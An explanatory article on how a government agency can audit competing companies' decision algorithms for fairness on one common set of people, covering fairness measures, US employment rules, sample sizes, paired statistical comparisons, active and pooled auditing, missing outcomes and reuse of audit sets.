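# Government fairness audits of competing companies' algorithms on one common set of people

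## What it means to audit several companies on the same people

A fairness audit examines how an algorithm's results differ between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. The auditor checks who gets a job interview, a loan or a low insurance premium, and whom the algorithm wrongly refuses. In face recognition, the auditor checks whom the algorithm mistakes for someone else.

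Several companies often sell algorithms for the same decision. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that many employers buy them from the same few vendors. A public agency can compare such products by running all of them on one fixed group of people, called the common audit set. The set may contain real records (such as past loan applications), recruited volunteers, or profiles of invented people. The company that builds a model is the provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions, such as an employer or a bank, is the deployer. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex or age.

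### The procedure

To audit a single model, a regulator assembles a set of queries, submits them, and estimates a fairness measure from the model's decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes this procedure for language models.

1. The agency settles the rules: which decision it is testing, which protected groups it will compare, which measure it will use and how large a difference it will tolerate. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which sets out a protocol for insurance, has auditors fix all such choices before they examine any data. Otherwise someone could pick, afterwards, the measure on which a favoured company looks best.
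2. It chooses the people. They need to resemble the people whom the models serve in practice, and there must be enough of them for real differences to stand out from chance.
3. It obtains a copy of each provider's model, or sends the cases to the provider's own service.
4. It records one output per person per company: a yes or no, a score, or a price. This gives a table with a row for each person and a column for each company.
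5. It adds each person's group and, where anyone knows it, the right answer (did this borrower repay?), and computes the measures for every column.
6. It compares the columns, then publishes the results or acts on them.

Bommasani and colleagues did something close to this with the models of one vendor, pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play online games. The models are deterministic, so the same gameplay always produces the same score. The researchers could therefore use the stored gameplay of people who had applied for one position to compute what every other pymetrics model would have recommended. In a government comparison, the models belong to competing companies.

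### Comparing who gets selected

The simplest measures need only the selection rate, which is the share of people in a group who are selected.

demographic parity gap = | selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2 |

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) uses the first formula in its mathematical model of an audit, where an outside auditor sees only a company's predictions on a fixed set of people. The second formula is the usual one in American employment law. In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and three other federal agencies said they would generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference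 can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unlike the normal one. An employer may also keep using a test with adverse impact after validating it, which roughly means showing that it relates to job performance.

For the statistical half of the question, Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and p as the selection rate of both groups together, it is

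z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

A z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

Take an audit set with 100 people in each of two groups, and two companies.

| | Selected, group 1 | Selected, group 2 | Gap | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 42 | 18 points | 0.70 | 2.55 |
| Company B | 50 | 45 | 5 points | 0.90 | 0.71 |

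Company A fails the four-fifths rule by a difference that chance does not easily explain, while Company B passes. Since both models scored the same 200 people, Company A cannot blame its result on an unusual batch of applicants.

The gap and the ratio can still give different impressions of how serious a difference is. A third company that selected 10% of one group and 7% of the other would have the same ratio as Company A, 0.70, but a gap of only three percentage points. A model's strictness therefore affects the comparison. If the models produce scores, the agency may want to set each company's cut-off so that all of them select the same number of people.

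The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employers might assess the adverse impact of AI selection tools under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination. But in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The opinion acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October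 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII would remain in place after rescission, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. The ratio also remains a good statistic, whatever threshold an agency attaches to it.

### Comparing mistakes

Selection rates leave open whether the selected people were the right ones. Suppose the agency knows that exactly 50 people in each group would do the job well, and that the selections in the example break down like this (the figures are invented):

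| | Qualified but refused, group 1 | Qualified but refused, group 2 | Unqualified but selected, group 1 | Unqualified but selected, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Company B | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The totals are the same as before, but Company B now looks much worse. It rejects half of the qualified people in group 2, and its choices within that group are hardly better than chance. It reached a respectable impact ratio by selecting 20 unqualified people from that group.

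Two rates capture this:

false negative rate = qualified people refused ÷ all qualified people

false positive rate = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people

The error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in either the false positive rate or the false negative rate. The gap in false negatives is 16 points at Company A and 40 points at Company B. Which error harms the person depends on what a "positive" means. A false negative harms a job applicant. If the algorithm predicts crime, a positive is a prediction that the person will offend, so a false positive may deprive an innocent person of their liberty.

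To measure error rates, an auditor needs to know the right answer for each person, which is often hard to establish. A bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer does not see the work of people it never hired. Insurance regulators can partly avoid this problem. Under one of the two criteria in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, the auditor compares the prices that groups pay after controlling for risk factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. The auditor then doesn't need a right answer for each person, but people can still dispute which risk factors the regulator should accept.

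### Why an agency has to choose a measure

In the example, the same share of each group was qualified. When this share, called the base rate, differs between groups, the measures start to conflict.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the best-known dispute over this, which concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. It was arithmetically possible for both claims to be true.

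Suppose a hiring model screens two groups of 100 people. In both groups, it selects 80% of the qualified people, and 80% of those it selects are qualified. Group 1 has 50 qualified people, so the model selects 40 of them along with 10 who are not qualified. Group 2 has 30 qualified people, so it selects 24 of them along with 6 who are not. The false positive rates are then 10 out of 50, or 20%, and 6 out of 70, or 8.6%. The impact ratio is 30 to 50, or 0.60, well short of four-fifths. To raise it to 0.80 by selecting more of group 2, the provider would have to add ten people, and at least four of them would be unqualified because only six qualified people remain.

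No cleverer model escapes this, short of one that makes no mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with the identity behind it, which holds for any classifier that answers yes or no:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ. The economics text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to derive the equivalent result that if two groups have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate, their base rates must be equal too.

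Smola and Smola prove a more general version for scores. They consider three requirements: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same true outcome (which amounts to equal error rates at every cut-off), and the same meaning of a given score in both groups. When base rates differ, no informative score can meet any two of these requirements unless it predicts perfectly. These results apply to exact equality. If an agency allows a tolerance, two requirements are easier to meet together, but this becomes harder as the difference in base rates grows.

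So the agency has to decide which harm it cares about most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. For a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold, it recommends calibration. However, the philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. It also points out that, in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so the problem is not limited to race.

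An agency cannot avoid choosing among fairness measures by using all of them. Smola and Smola prove a theorem that, whenever the data of two groups differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. Many of the criteria the theorem covers are mathematical functions that correspond to no recognisable harm, so the result is less damaging to an agency than it may sound. But it does mean that passing a checklist does not prove a model is fair in general.

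### Changing one thing about a person

All the measures so far compare groups. Matched profiles test how a model treats an individual. The agency constructs pairs of people who are identical except for one characteristic, such as a name or a birthplace, submits both to every model, and counts the pairs in which the answer changes:

net difference = (pairs where only the first version succeeds − pairs where only the second does) ÷ all pairs

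The advantage of using pairs is that nobody needs to know who is really qualified. The right answer is the same for both members of a pair, so a systematic difference in their results has to come from the characteristic that the agency changed. Researchers have long tested hiring with résumés that include racialised names or gender-stereotyped activities such as softball.

Swapping names misses differences that arise from anything else about a person. The games that pymetrics uses do not overtly contain demographic information, so there is no name to swap, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in the recommendations. Conversely, a model can mark down every applicant with a certain kind of name and still select both groups at similar rates, because the applicants it marks down happen to have stronger records. An agency that wants to detect both problems needs to compare selection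 rates as well as swap names.

### Why companies' own figures do not line up

An impact ratio depends on both the model and the people it scored. Suppose a model selects 70% of applicants who hold a certain certificate and 20% of those who do not, regardless of group. At one employer, half of each group holds the certificate, so the model selects 45% of both groups and the impact ratio is 1.00. At a second employer, 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 hold it, so the same model selects 60% and 40%, for a ratio of 0.67. If two providers sold this model, one to each employer, and published separate audits, a reader would conclude that one product was fair and the other discriminatory.

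Companies also make different choices about what to count. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues' data are consistent with this, with pooled rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply job by job, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. The data also have gaps, since only 40% of the applicants had reported their race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask.

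A common audit set removes these differences. The agency tests every provider's model on the same people with the same group labels, and it decides what counts as selection and whether to pool. Any remaining differences in the results come from the models or from chance. The results still depend on who is in the set, so a model that looks best on the agency's 200 people may not be best for a deployer whose applicants are quite different.

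The audit is also harder in practice if competing products take different inputs. For example, one company may read résumés while another has people play games. A file of old applications is then useless for the second company, so the agency has to recruit volunteers to go through each company's process.

### Who audits, and how much they can see

In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four UK regulators use "audit" for anything from checking a company's governance documents to testing outputs or inspecting a system's inner workings. Using a common audit set is a form of output testing.

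Auditors also differ in their independence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contractual tie to the company. Staff have the best access and can get faults fixed, but companies seldom publish the findings. (In one exception, it became public in 2018 that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.) Contractors fall between staff and third parties in independence. When outside researchers examined pymetrics' code under contract, the company marketed the work as a third-party audit. Other academics objected because pymetrics had paid for the work and its employees were among the co-authors. An agency that runs its own comparison is a third party, and unlike a journalist or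 an academic, it may have legal power to demand cooperation.

An agency with query access, also called black-box access, can submit cases to a company's algorithm and receive the outputs. With inside access, it can also examine the model, training data, code or documentation. An agency that runs a sealed copy of a model on its own computers controls the test conditions but still has only query access.

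Query access can reveal more or less of a model's output. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares auditors who see only decisions with auditors who see scores, or the raw values from which a model computes its probabilities. Scores are worth asking for because they let the agency work out what would happen at any cut-off, while decisions show only what happens at the cut-off the company chose.

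Access to a company's internal systems helps to explain a result but is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), which is about social media platforms, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that reading code can reveal what a system optimises for, but that its effects are hard to see there. In the pymetrics case, the contracted researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained all of them to avoid adverse impact during training. Bommasani and colleagues examined outcomes for real applicants across the company's models and found adverse impact anyway. The Institute wants regulators to have both kinds of evidence, along with interviews and internal policies.

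### The model and the system around it

People encounter a model only as part of a deployed system, in which someone has chosen a threshold, someone may review the output, and the input comes from whatever source the deployer uses.

The threshold alone can change an audit's verdict. By default, pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, but some of its clients divide the recommended applicants further, and others sort everyone into five tiers. Suppose a model scores 60% of one group and 50% of another above 0.5, and 20% and 12% above 0.8. An employer who interviews everyone above 0.5 has an impact ratio of 0.83, while one who interviews only those above 0.8 has a ratio of 0.60.

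Employers choose whom to interview from the people pymetrics recommends, and they typically reject the rest without reviewing them. Their choices can widen or narrow any gap the model left. The UK regulators call the whole arrangement a "decision architecture" and say they are concerned with the overall process that leads to a decision. The EEOC's Guidelines likewise start with the total selection process for a job, and if that process shows no adverse impact, the federal agencies will not usually examine its parts. A provider could therefore do badly on a common audit set while its customers stay within the rule, and the reverse can also happen.

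A company may have many models to audit. Pymetrics, for example, trains a separate model for each client, using the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of success. To compare pymetrics with a rival, an agency would have to specify the job and give both companies the same example employees, or accept that it is testing only one of hundreds of configurations.

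## How many people, which people, and how precisely models can be compared

The people in a common audit set are a sample from a much larger group of applicants or borrowers, and a different sample would have given each company a somewhat different result. An agency therefore needs to know how far a measured gap may be from the true one, and how large a difference between two companies must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. We assume for now that every company answers the agency's queries honestly.

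### The margin on one company's gap

Record a person's outcome as 1 if the model selects them and 0 if it does not. When a model selects a share s of a group, these outcomes have a variance of s(1 − s), and their average over n people has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. The two groups consist of different people, so the chance errors in their selection rates are independent and the variances add up. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the demographic parity gap:

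SE(gap) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ )

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that this error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. About 95% of large samples therefore give a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, a distance called the margin of error.

Suppose a model selects 60% of one group and 50% of the other, with 1,000 people in each. The standard error of the 10-point gap is √(0.24/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points, and the margin of error is 4.3 points. The true gap probably lies between 5.7 and 14.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

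| People per group | Margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.7 |
| 250 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.2 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 |

If the true gap is five percentage points, a test with 1,000 people per group will miss it nearly four times in ten. An agency that wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about 1,540 people per group.

The margin also matters when an agency compares a gap with a fixed limit. If the limit is five points and a company's measured gap is three, the interval runs from below zero to above seven, so the company has neither passed nor failed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audited the same models repeatedly, changing only the numerical conditions of the computation. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the five-point limit flipped between pass and fail, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The verdicts shared records,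 so these counts are only suggestive, but they support a third verdict of "undetermined" for companies whose interval contains the limit.

The uncertainty from testing only 2,000 people applies to conclusions about people outside that set. If a model always gives the same answer to the same case, its measured gap between groups is exact for the 2,000 people tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. An agency that ranks companies has to state whether its ranking describes only the people tested or the wider population.

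### Why the same people sharpen a comparison

Now suppose that the agency wants to know whether Company A's gap is larger than Company B's. The error in the difference between the two gaps is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B) )

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two estimated gaps. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

If the agency tests each company on a separate sample, ρ is 0. With 1,000 people per group and the same selection rates as before, the standard error is 3.1 points and the margin of error is 6.1 points. If Company A's measured gap were five points larger than Company B's, the agency could not rule out chance as the explanation.

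Testing both companies on the same people makes the comparison more precise. If the draw happens to include unusually strong candidates from group 1, both companies will tend to select more of them, and both gaps will come out too large. This shared error cancels when the agency subtracts one gap from the other. With ρ at 0.7, the margin falls from 6.1 points to 3.4. To get that precision from separate samples, the agency would need about 3,300 people per group for each company.

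The gain from using a common set of people depends on how alike the models' decisions are. When two companies each select about half of each group, a correlation of 0.7 between their decisions means that they agree on roughly 85% of people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether 0.7 is realistic. In that study, 20 language models from five companies rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and the researchers labelled 450 of the pairings by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and the correlation was higher for more accurate models. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.7 correlation between decisions. Converting ratings into yes or no lowers the correlation (to about 0.45, for bell-shaped ratings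 cut in the middle), while the models' shared ability to recognise a good candidate raises it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) suggests a more cautious correlation of about 0.5. Across many tests of language models, it found that the difference between two models' scores had roughly the same variance as a single model's score. With that correlation, the margin on the difference between two companies in the example would be 4.3 points, the same as on one company's gap. Wang's data are scores on test questions, so they too are only a guide.

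Fortunately the agency doesn't have to guess ρ, because its own table contains the answer. For each person it subtracts Company B's decision from Company A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The average of these numbers in group 1 minus their average in group 2 is the difference between the companies' gaps, and their variance gives the standard error directly:

SE(A − B) = √( variance in group 1 ÷ n₁ + variance in group 2 ÷ n₂ )

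When both companies make the same decision about a person, that person adds zero to the measured difference between the companies. So if each group's selection rate is similar at both companies, the margin of error depends mostly on how often the companies make different decisions about the same person.

Language models may answer the same case differently on different runs. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of cases, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. An agency can reduce prediction noise by submitting each case several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to tell them apart. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Turning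 down a model's randomness setting is a poor substitute for averaging, because it can change the average answer and the agency would be testing a version of the product that nobody uses.

### Comparing a whole market

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of companies, from 6 pairs for four companies to 45 for ten. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%. A single overall test of whether the models differ at all gave a false positive in about 5% of runs.

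Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models looked different before the correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. Pairing made little difference to the count, so an agency that uses a common set may still be unable to separate some close competitors. In the hiring example, correcting for six pairs widens the margin of error on the difference between two companies from 3.4 points to 4.5.

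Another mistake is to treat related cases as independent. If an agency writes 50 base résumés and makes 20 variants of each, it has 1,000 cases but far fewer than 1,000 separate people. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations of clustered questions, the correct standard error of a model's score was between 1.4 and 2.1 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The agency can avoid this mistake by treating each base résumé, household or employer as a cluster and computing the variance between clusters.

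### Small and intersecting groups

A model may treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average and still treat Black women badly. Testing for this requires splitting the set into smaller groups. If Black women make up 5% of a set of 2,000, there are 100 of them, and the margin of error on the gap between them and everyone else is about 10 percentage points. A random draw would need about 20,000 people to include 1,000 Black women. If the agency recruits by quota and wants 1,000 people for every combination of two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands, it needs 30,000. It would also be making 30 comparisons, so at the 5% level a perfectly fair model would on average show one or two "significant" disparities.

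Existing data sets include far too few people. In the clinical benchmark that *KAISEN* (2026) describes, the median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

Comparing error rates requires even more people, because a false negative rate is calculated only from people who were qualified. If 300 of the 1,000 people in each group are qualified and a model rejects a fifth of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' false negative rates is 6.4 percentage points. *Same Model, Different People* compared true positive rates by race in hospital data, based on 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

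Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be for an audit to detect discrimination against it. If a model refuses half of all people, a group of ten can show a statistically significant disadvantage only if the model refuses at least nine of them. If it refuses 90% of everyone, as a selective employer's model might, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size the model must refuse every one. For sparse groups, the researchers use a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all possible splits of the population as equally likely and updates on the observed counts. The resulting interval is more trustworthy than one from the normal approximation, but still wide. An agency that cares about a particular intersection therefore has to choose it before recruiting and over-represent it.

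### Choosing cases as the answers come in

The agency can sometimes use far fewer cases if it chooses each one based on the previous answers rather than choosing them all in advance.

Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a secret cut-off on a credit score from 0 to 1,000. An auditor who knows that the rule has this form can submit an applicant with a score of 500, then one with 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten queries locate the cut-off to within a point. If the auditor also knows how scores are distributed in each group, they can then calculate the gap in acceptance rates, which would have taken thousands of queries to estimate by random sampling.

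Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalise this idea. Their auditor knows how people's characteristics are distributed and which family the company's model belongs to, such as all linear classifiers, but not which member of the family the company uses. After each answer, the auditor discards every model that would have answered differently, and the remaining models form the version space. The auditor then calculates the largest and smallest parity gaps among these models. If the two are close enough, it stops and reports the midpoint. Otherwise it submits the case that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. To get within ε of the true gap, random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². For linear classifiers with few inputs and well-behaved data, existing learning methods need a number that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.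 Yan and Zhang proved that their procedure is optimal among deterministic ones, but it is too slow to compute for realistic families, so they also designed a more practical randomised version.

No auditor can list all the models that a large language model might be. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, get round this with a method called BAFA, for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. It uses small stand-in models built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model:

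1. The auditor submits a starter set of cases that covers both groups and records the scores.
2. It trains two stand-ins. Both must reproduce the recorded scores to within a tolerance, but one makes the fairness gap as large as it can and the other as small as it can.
3. The distance between the two gaps measures what the auditor still doesn't know.
4. The auditor submits the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats from step 2 until the distance is small enough.

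The fairness measure is the difference between groups in AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Hartmann and colleagues first tested a hate-speech detector they had deliberately made unfair. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring the error down to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. They also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries on that model and sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the gap on GPT-4.1-mini narrowed to 148 queries against 212, and BAFA did worse than sampling for the first hundred or so queries. The intervals also contained the true value less often on GPT-4.1-mini because BERT resembles it so little, and the researchers advise against treating them as guarantees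 for that model.

BAFA also has a drawback for an agency comparing companies. It picks the cases that are informative about one particular model, so each company would get different cases and the agency would lose the advantage of pairing. It reduces the number of queries, but not the number of people the auditor needs data on. In both tests, the auditor started from a pool of about 50,000 cases with known groups and known right answers. The method therefore suits repeated checks of a single company after each update, or services that charge heavily per query. For a comparison across a market, sending every company data on the same few thousand people is simpler and easier to defend.

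### Pooling among auditors

Several regulators, or a regulator and civil-society groups, may each hold part of what an audit needs. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studied auditors who examine the same model for different characteristics, such as sex and race. Because every person submitted to the model has both, each auditor can also use the model's answers about the people the other submitted. In simulations on three data sets, two auditors who shared these answers reduced their average error by 17% to 25%. Doubling a random sample would reduce it by 29%, but each auditor had balanced its sample for the characteristic it was examining.

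Planning the queries together in advance was less useful than it seems. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so if five auditors divide their queries equally among them, each combination gets about 3% of the queries. Real populations are spread unevenly across the combinations, so one that contains a large share of all people still gets only 3%, which makes the estimate for the whole population less accurate. On the largest data set, drawn from US census surveys, the error had begun to rise again by the fifth auditor, while sharing answers afterwards kept helping.

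When auditors hold data on different people from one population facing one decision, they need to add up their counts, not average their gaps in selection rates. Suppose one auditor's file has 900 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, and the model selects 80% of each. Another auditor's file has 100 people from group 1 and 900 from group 2, and the model selects 20% of each. Both auditors measure a gap of zero, so the average gap is also zero. But across both files, the model selects 740 of 1,000 people in group 1 and 260 of 1,000 in group 2, a gap of 48 points. If the files instead cover applicants for two different jobs, the separate gaps are closer to the comparison used in US employment guidelines.

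Auditors who add up their counts must trust one another to report them honestly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, from October 2026, examines audits in which some auditors secretly side with the company and report invented counts. In one test with 20 honest auditors, two false ones were enough to make a true gap of 23 points appear to fall within a five-point tolerance. Standard protections, such as taking the median report, work badly because an honest auditor with unusual applicants also looks like an outlier.

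The paper's defence compares each auditor's reports with its earlier ones. Auditors submit a fixed number of cases per round and share only the counts. An honest auditor draws from the same file every time, so its group mix and selection rates should vary only by chance. An auditor that keeps adjusting false figures to offset the honest ones will vary more. A report that is S standard deviations from the value expected from that auditor's history gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a report three standard deviations away gets a weight of one sixteenth. In simulations with up to 19 false auditors alongside the 20 honest ones, an unfair model passed in 97% of audits without a defence, 24% with the median and 3% with the new method. Audits of models just outside the tolerance remained the hardest to protect.

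The method assumes that the false auditors do not coordinate, and it detects inconsistency rather than falsehood. A more direct option, if the law lets a government agency see the underlying cases, is to resubmit a random sample of each partner's queries and check the answers.

### When the set does not resemble the applicants

Larger samples reduce only chance error. If the people in the audit set differ from those a deployer serves, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population. *P2NIA* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's true gap between men and women was one percentage point, but an auditor who tested it on people from Nebraska, Utah and four other states would have reached the wrong conclusion. The paper proves that the error can grow in proportion to the statistical distance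 between the two populations.

A gap in selection rates between groups (a parity gap) can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, and half of each group is qualified. It selects 50% of both groups, so there is no gap. If the qualified share of group 2 later falls to 30%, the model selects 38% of that group, which creates a 12-point gap even though its error rates are unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that error rates generally stay the same under such shifts, provided that the characteristics of qualified people in each group do not change, and neither do those of unqualified people. Error-rate gaps can therefore carry over from an audit set to a deployer better than parity gaps can.

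An agency can reweight its results to correct for some differences between the audit set and a deployer's applicants. In the earlier example, the model selects 70% of certificate holders and 20% of everyone else. If half of each group in the audit set holds the certificate, but an employer's applicants include 80% holders in group 1 and 40% in group 2, the agency gives certificate holders more weight in group 1 and less in group 2. This recovers the employer's selection rates of 60% and 40%, so the agency can use one table for many deployers. Reweighting makes the estimates less precise, however, and 1,000 people in group 1 now provide about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones. It also works only for characteristics that the agency has recorded, and it cannot help if the audit set contains nobody like the deployer's applicants.

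### People whose outcome nobody knows

Error rates may apply better to other groups of people, but the true outcomes needed to calculate them are missing for everyone a lender or employer turned away. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical audit, an agency runs Company A's new model on 1,000 past applicants from one group. The bank lent to 600 of them, of whom 540 repaid. It refused the other 400, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model refuses 50 of the 540 who repaid and 300 of the 400 the bank refused. Its false negative rate is the share of people who would repay that it refuses. If none of those 300 would have repaid but the other 100 would, the rate is 50 out of 640, or 8%. If all 300 would have repaid and the other 100 would not, it is 350 out of 840, or 42%. The true rate could be anywhere in this range, and testing more people of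 the same kind will not narrow it.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops the theory for such ranges. When it compares an algorithm with the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy, it makes the same assumption about the missing outcomes on both sides. An agency with a common audit set can do the same. Suppose Company B's model refuses the same 300 unknown people but 100 of the known good borrowers. Whether the unknown people would have repaid doesn't depend on the model, so Company B's false negative rate is higher by at least 5 points and at most 9, even though neither company's own rate is known to within 30 points. The comparison becomes less precise the more the models' decisions differ for the people with missing outcomes.

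To narrow the ranges, an agency needs assumptions or new data. It can train a model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes, but that model is trained on accepted people and may be wrong about refused people in ways that affect the audit. It can look up whether refused borrowers repaid a different lender. The best evidence would come from lenders that accept a small random share of the people they would normally refuse, but this costs money and leaves some borrowers with debts they can't repay.

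### How a set wears out

A common audit set loses value each time a company learns its score. Imagine that a company tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true gap of 8 points, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. With 1,000 people per group and independent errors, the winner will on average show a gap of about 4 points. If the versions are similar, so that their errors correlate at 0.7, it will show a little under 6. Nobody has cheated. The company has chosen the version that happened to suit these 2,000 people, and the next 2,000 will get the 8-point gap. (Deliberately tailoring answers to a test is a separate problem.)

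The distortion can grow when each version builds on the feedback for the last. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt studied this for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). If a leaderboard reports exact scores, k submissions on n test cases can push the reported score away from the truth by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Their leaderboard, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Competitors get no feedback on small lucky gains, so they can't build on them. The worst-case error grows only slowly, with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But it shrinks with the cube root of n, more slowly than ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root, so the guarantee is weak for a set of a few thousand people.

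*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a related method. The developer computes a figure, such as a selection rate, on its own data. The agency computes the same figure on the sealed set and compares the two, adding some random noise. If they roughly agree, the agency returns the developer's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the sealed figure with noise and counts this toward a fixed limit on corrections. Developers use up the limit mainly when their own figures are wrong, so the set can answer a very large number of other questions. In an experiment on random data, where no model could beat chance, an ordinary test set that the analyst had also used to choose variables made the model look clearly better than chance. The reusable set correctly showed that it was not.

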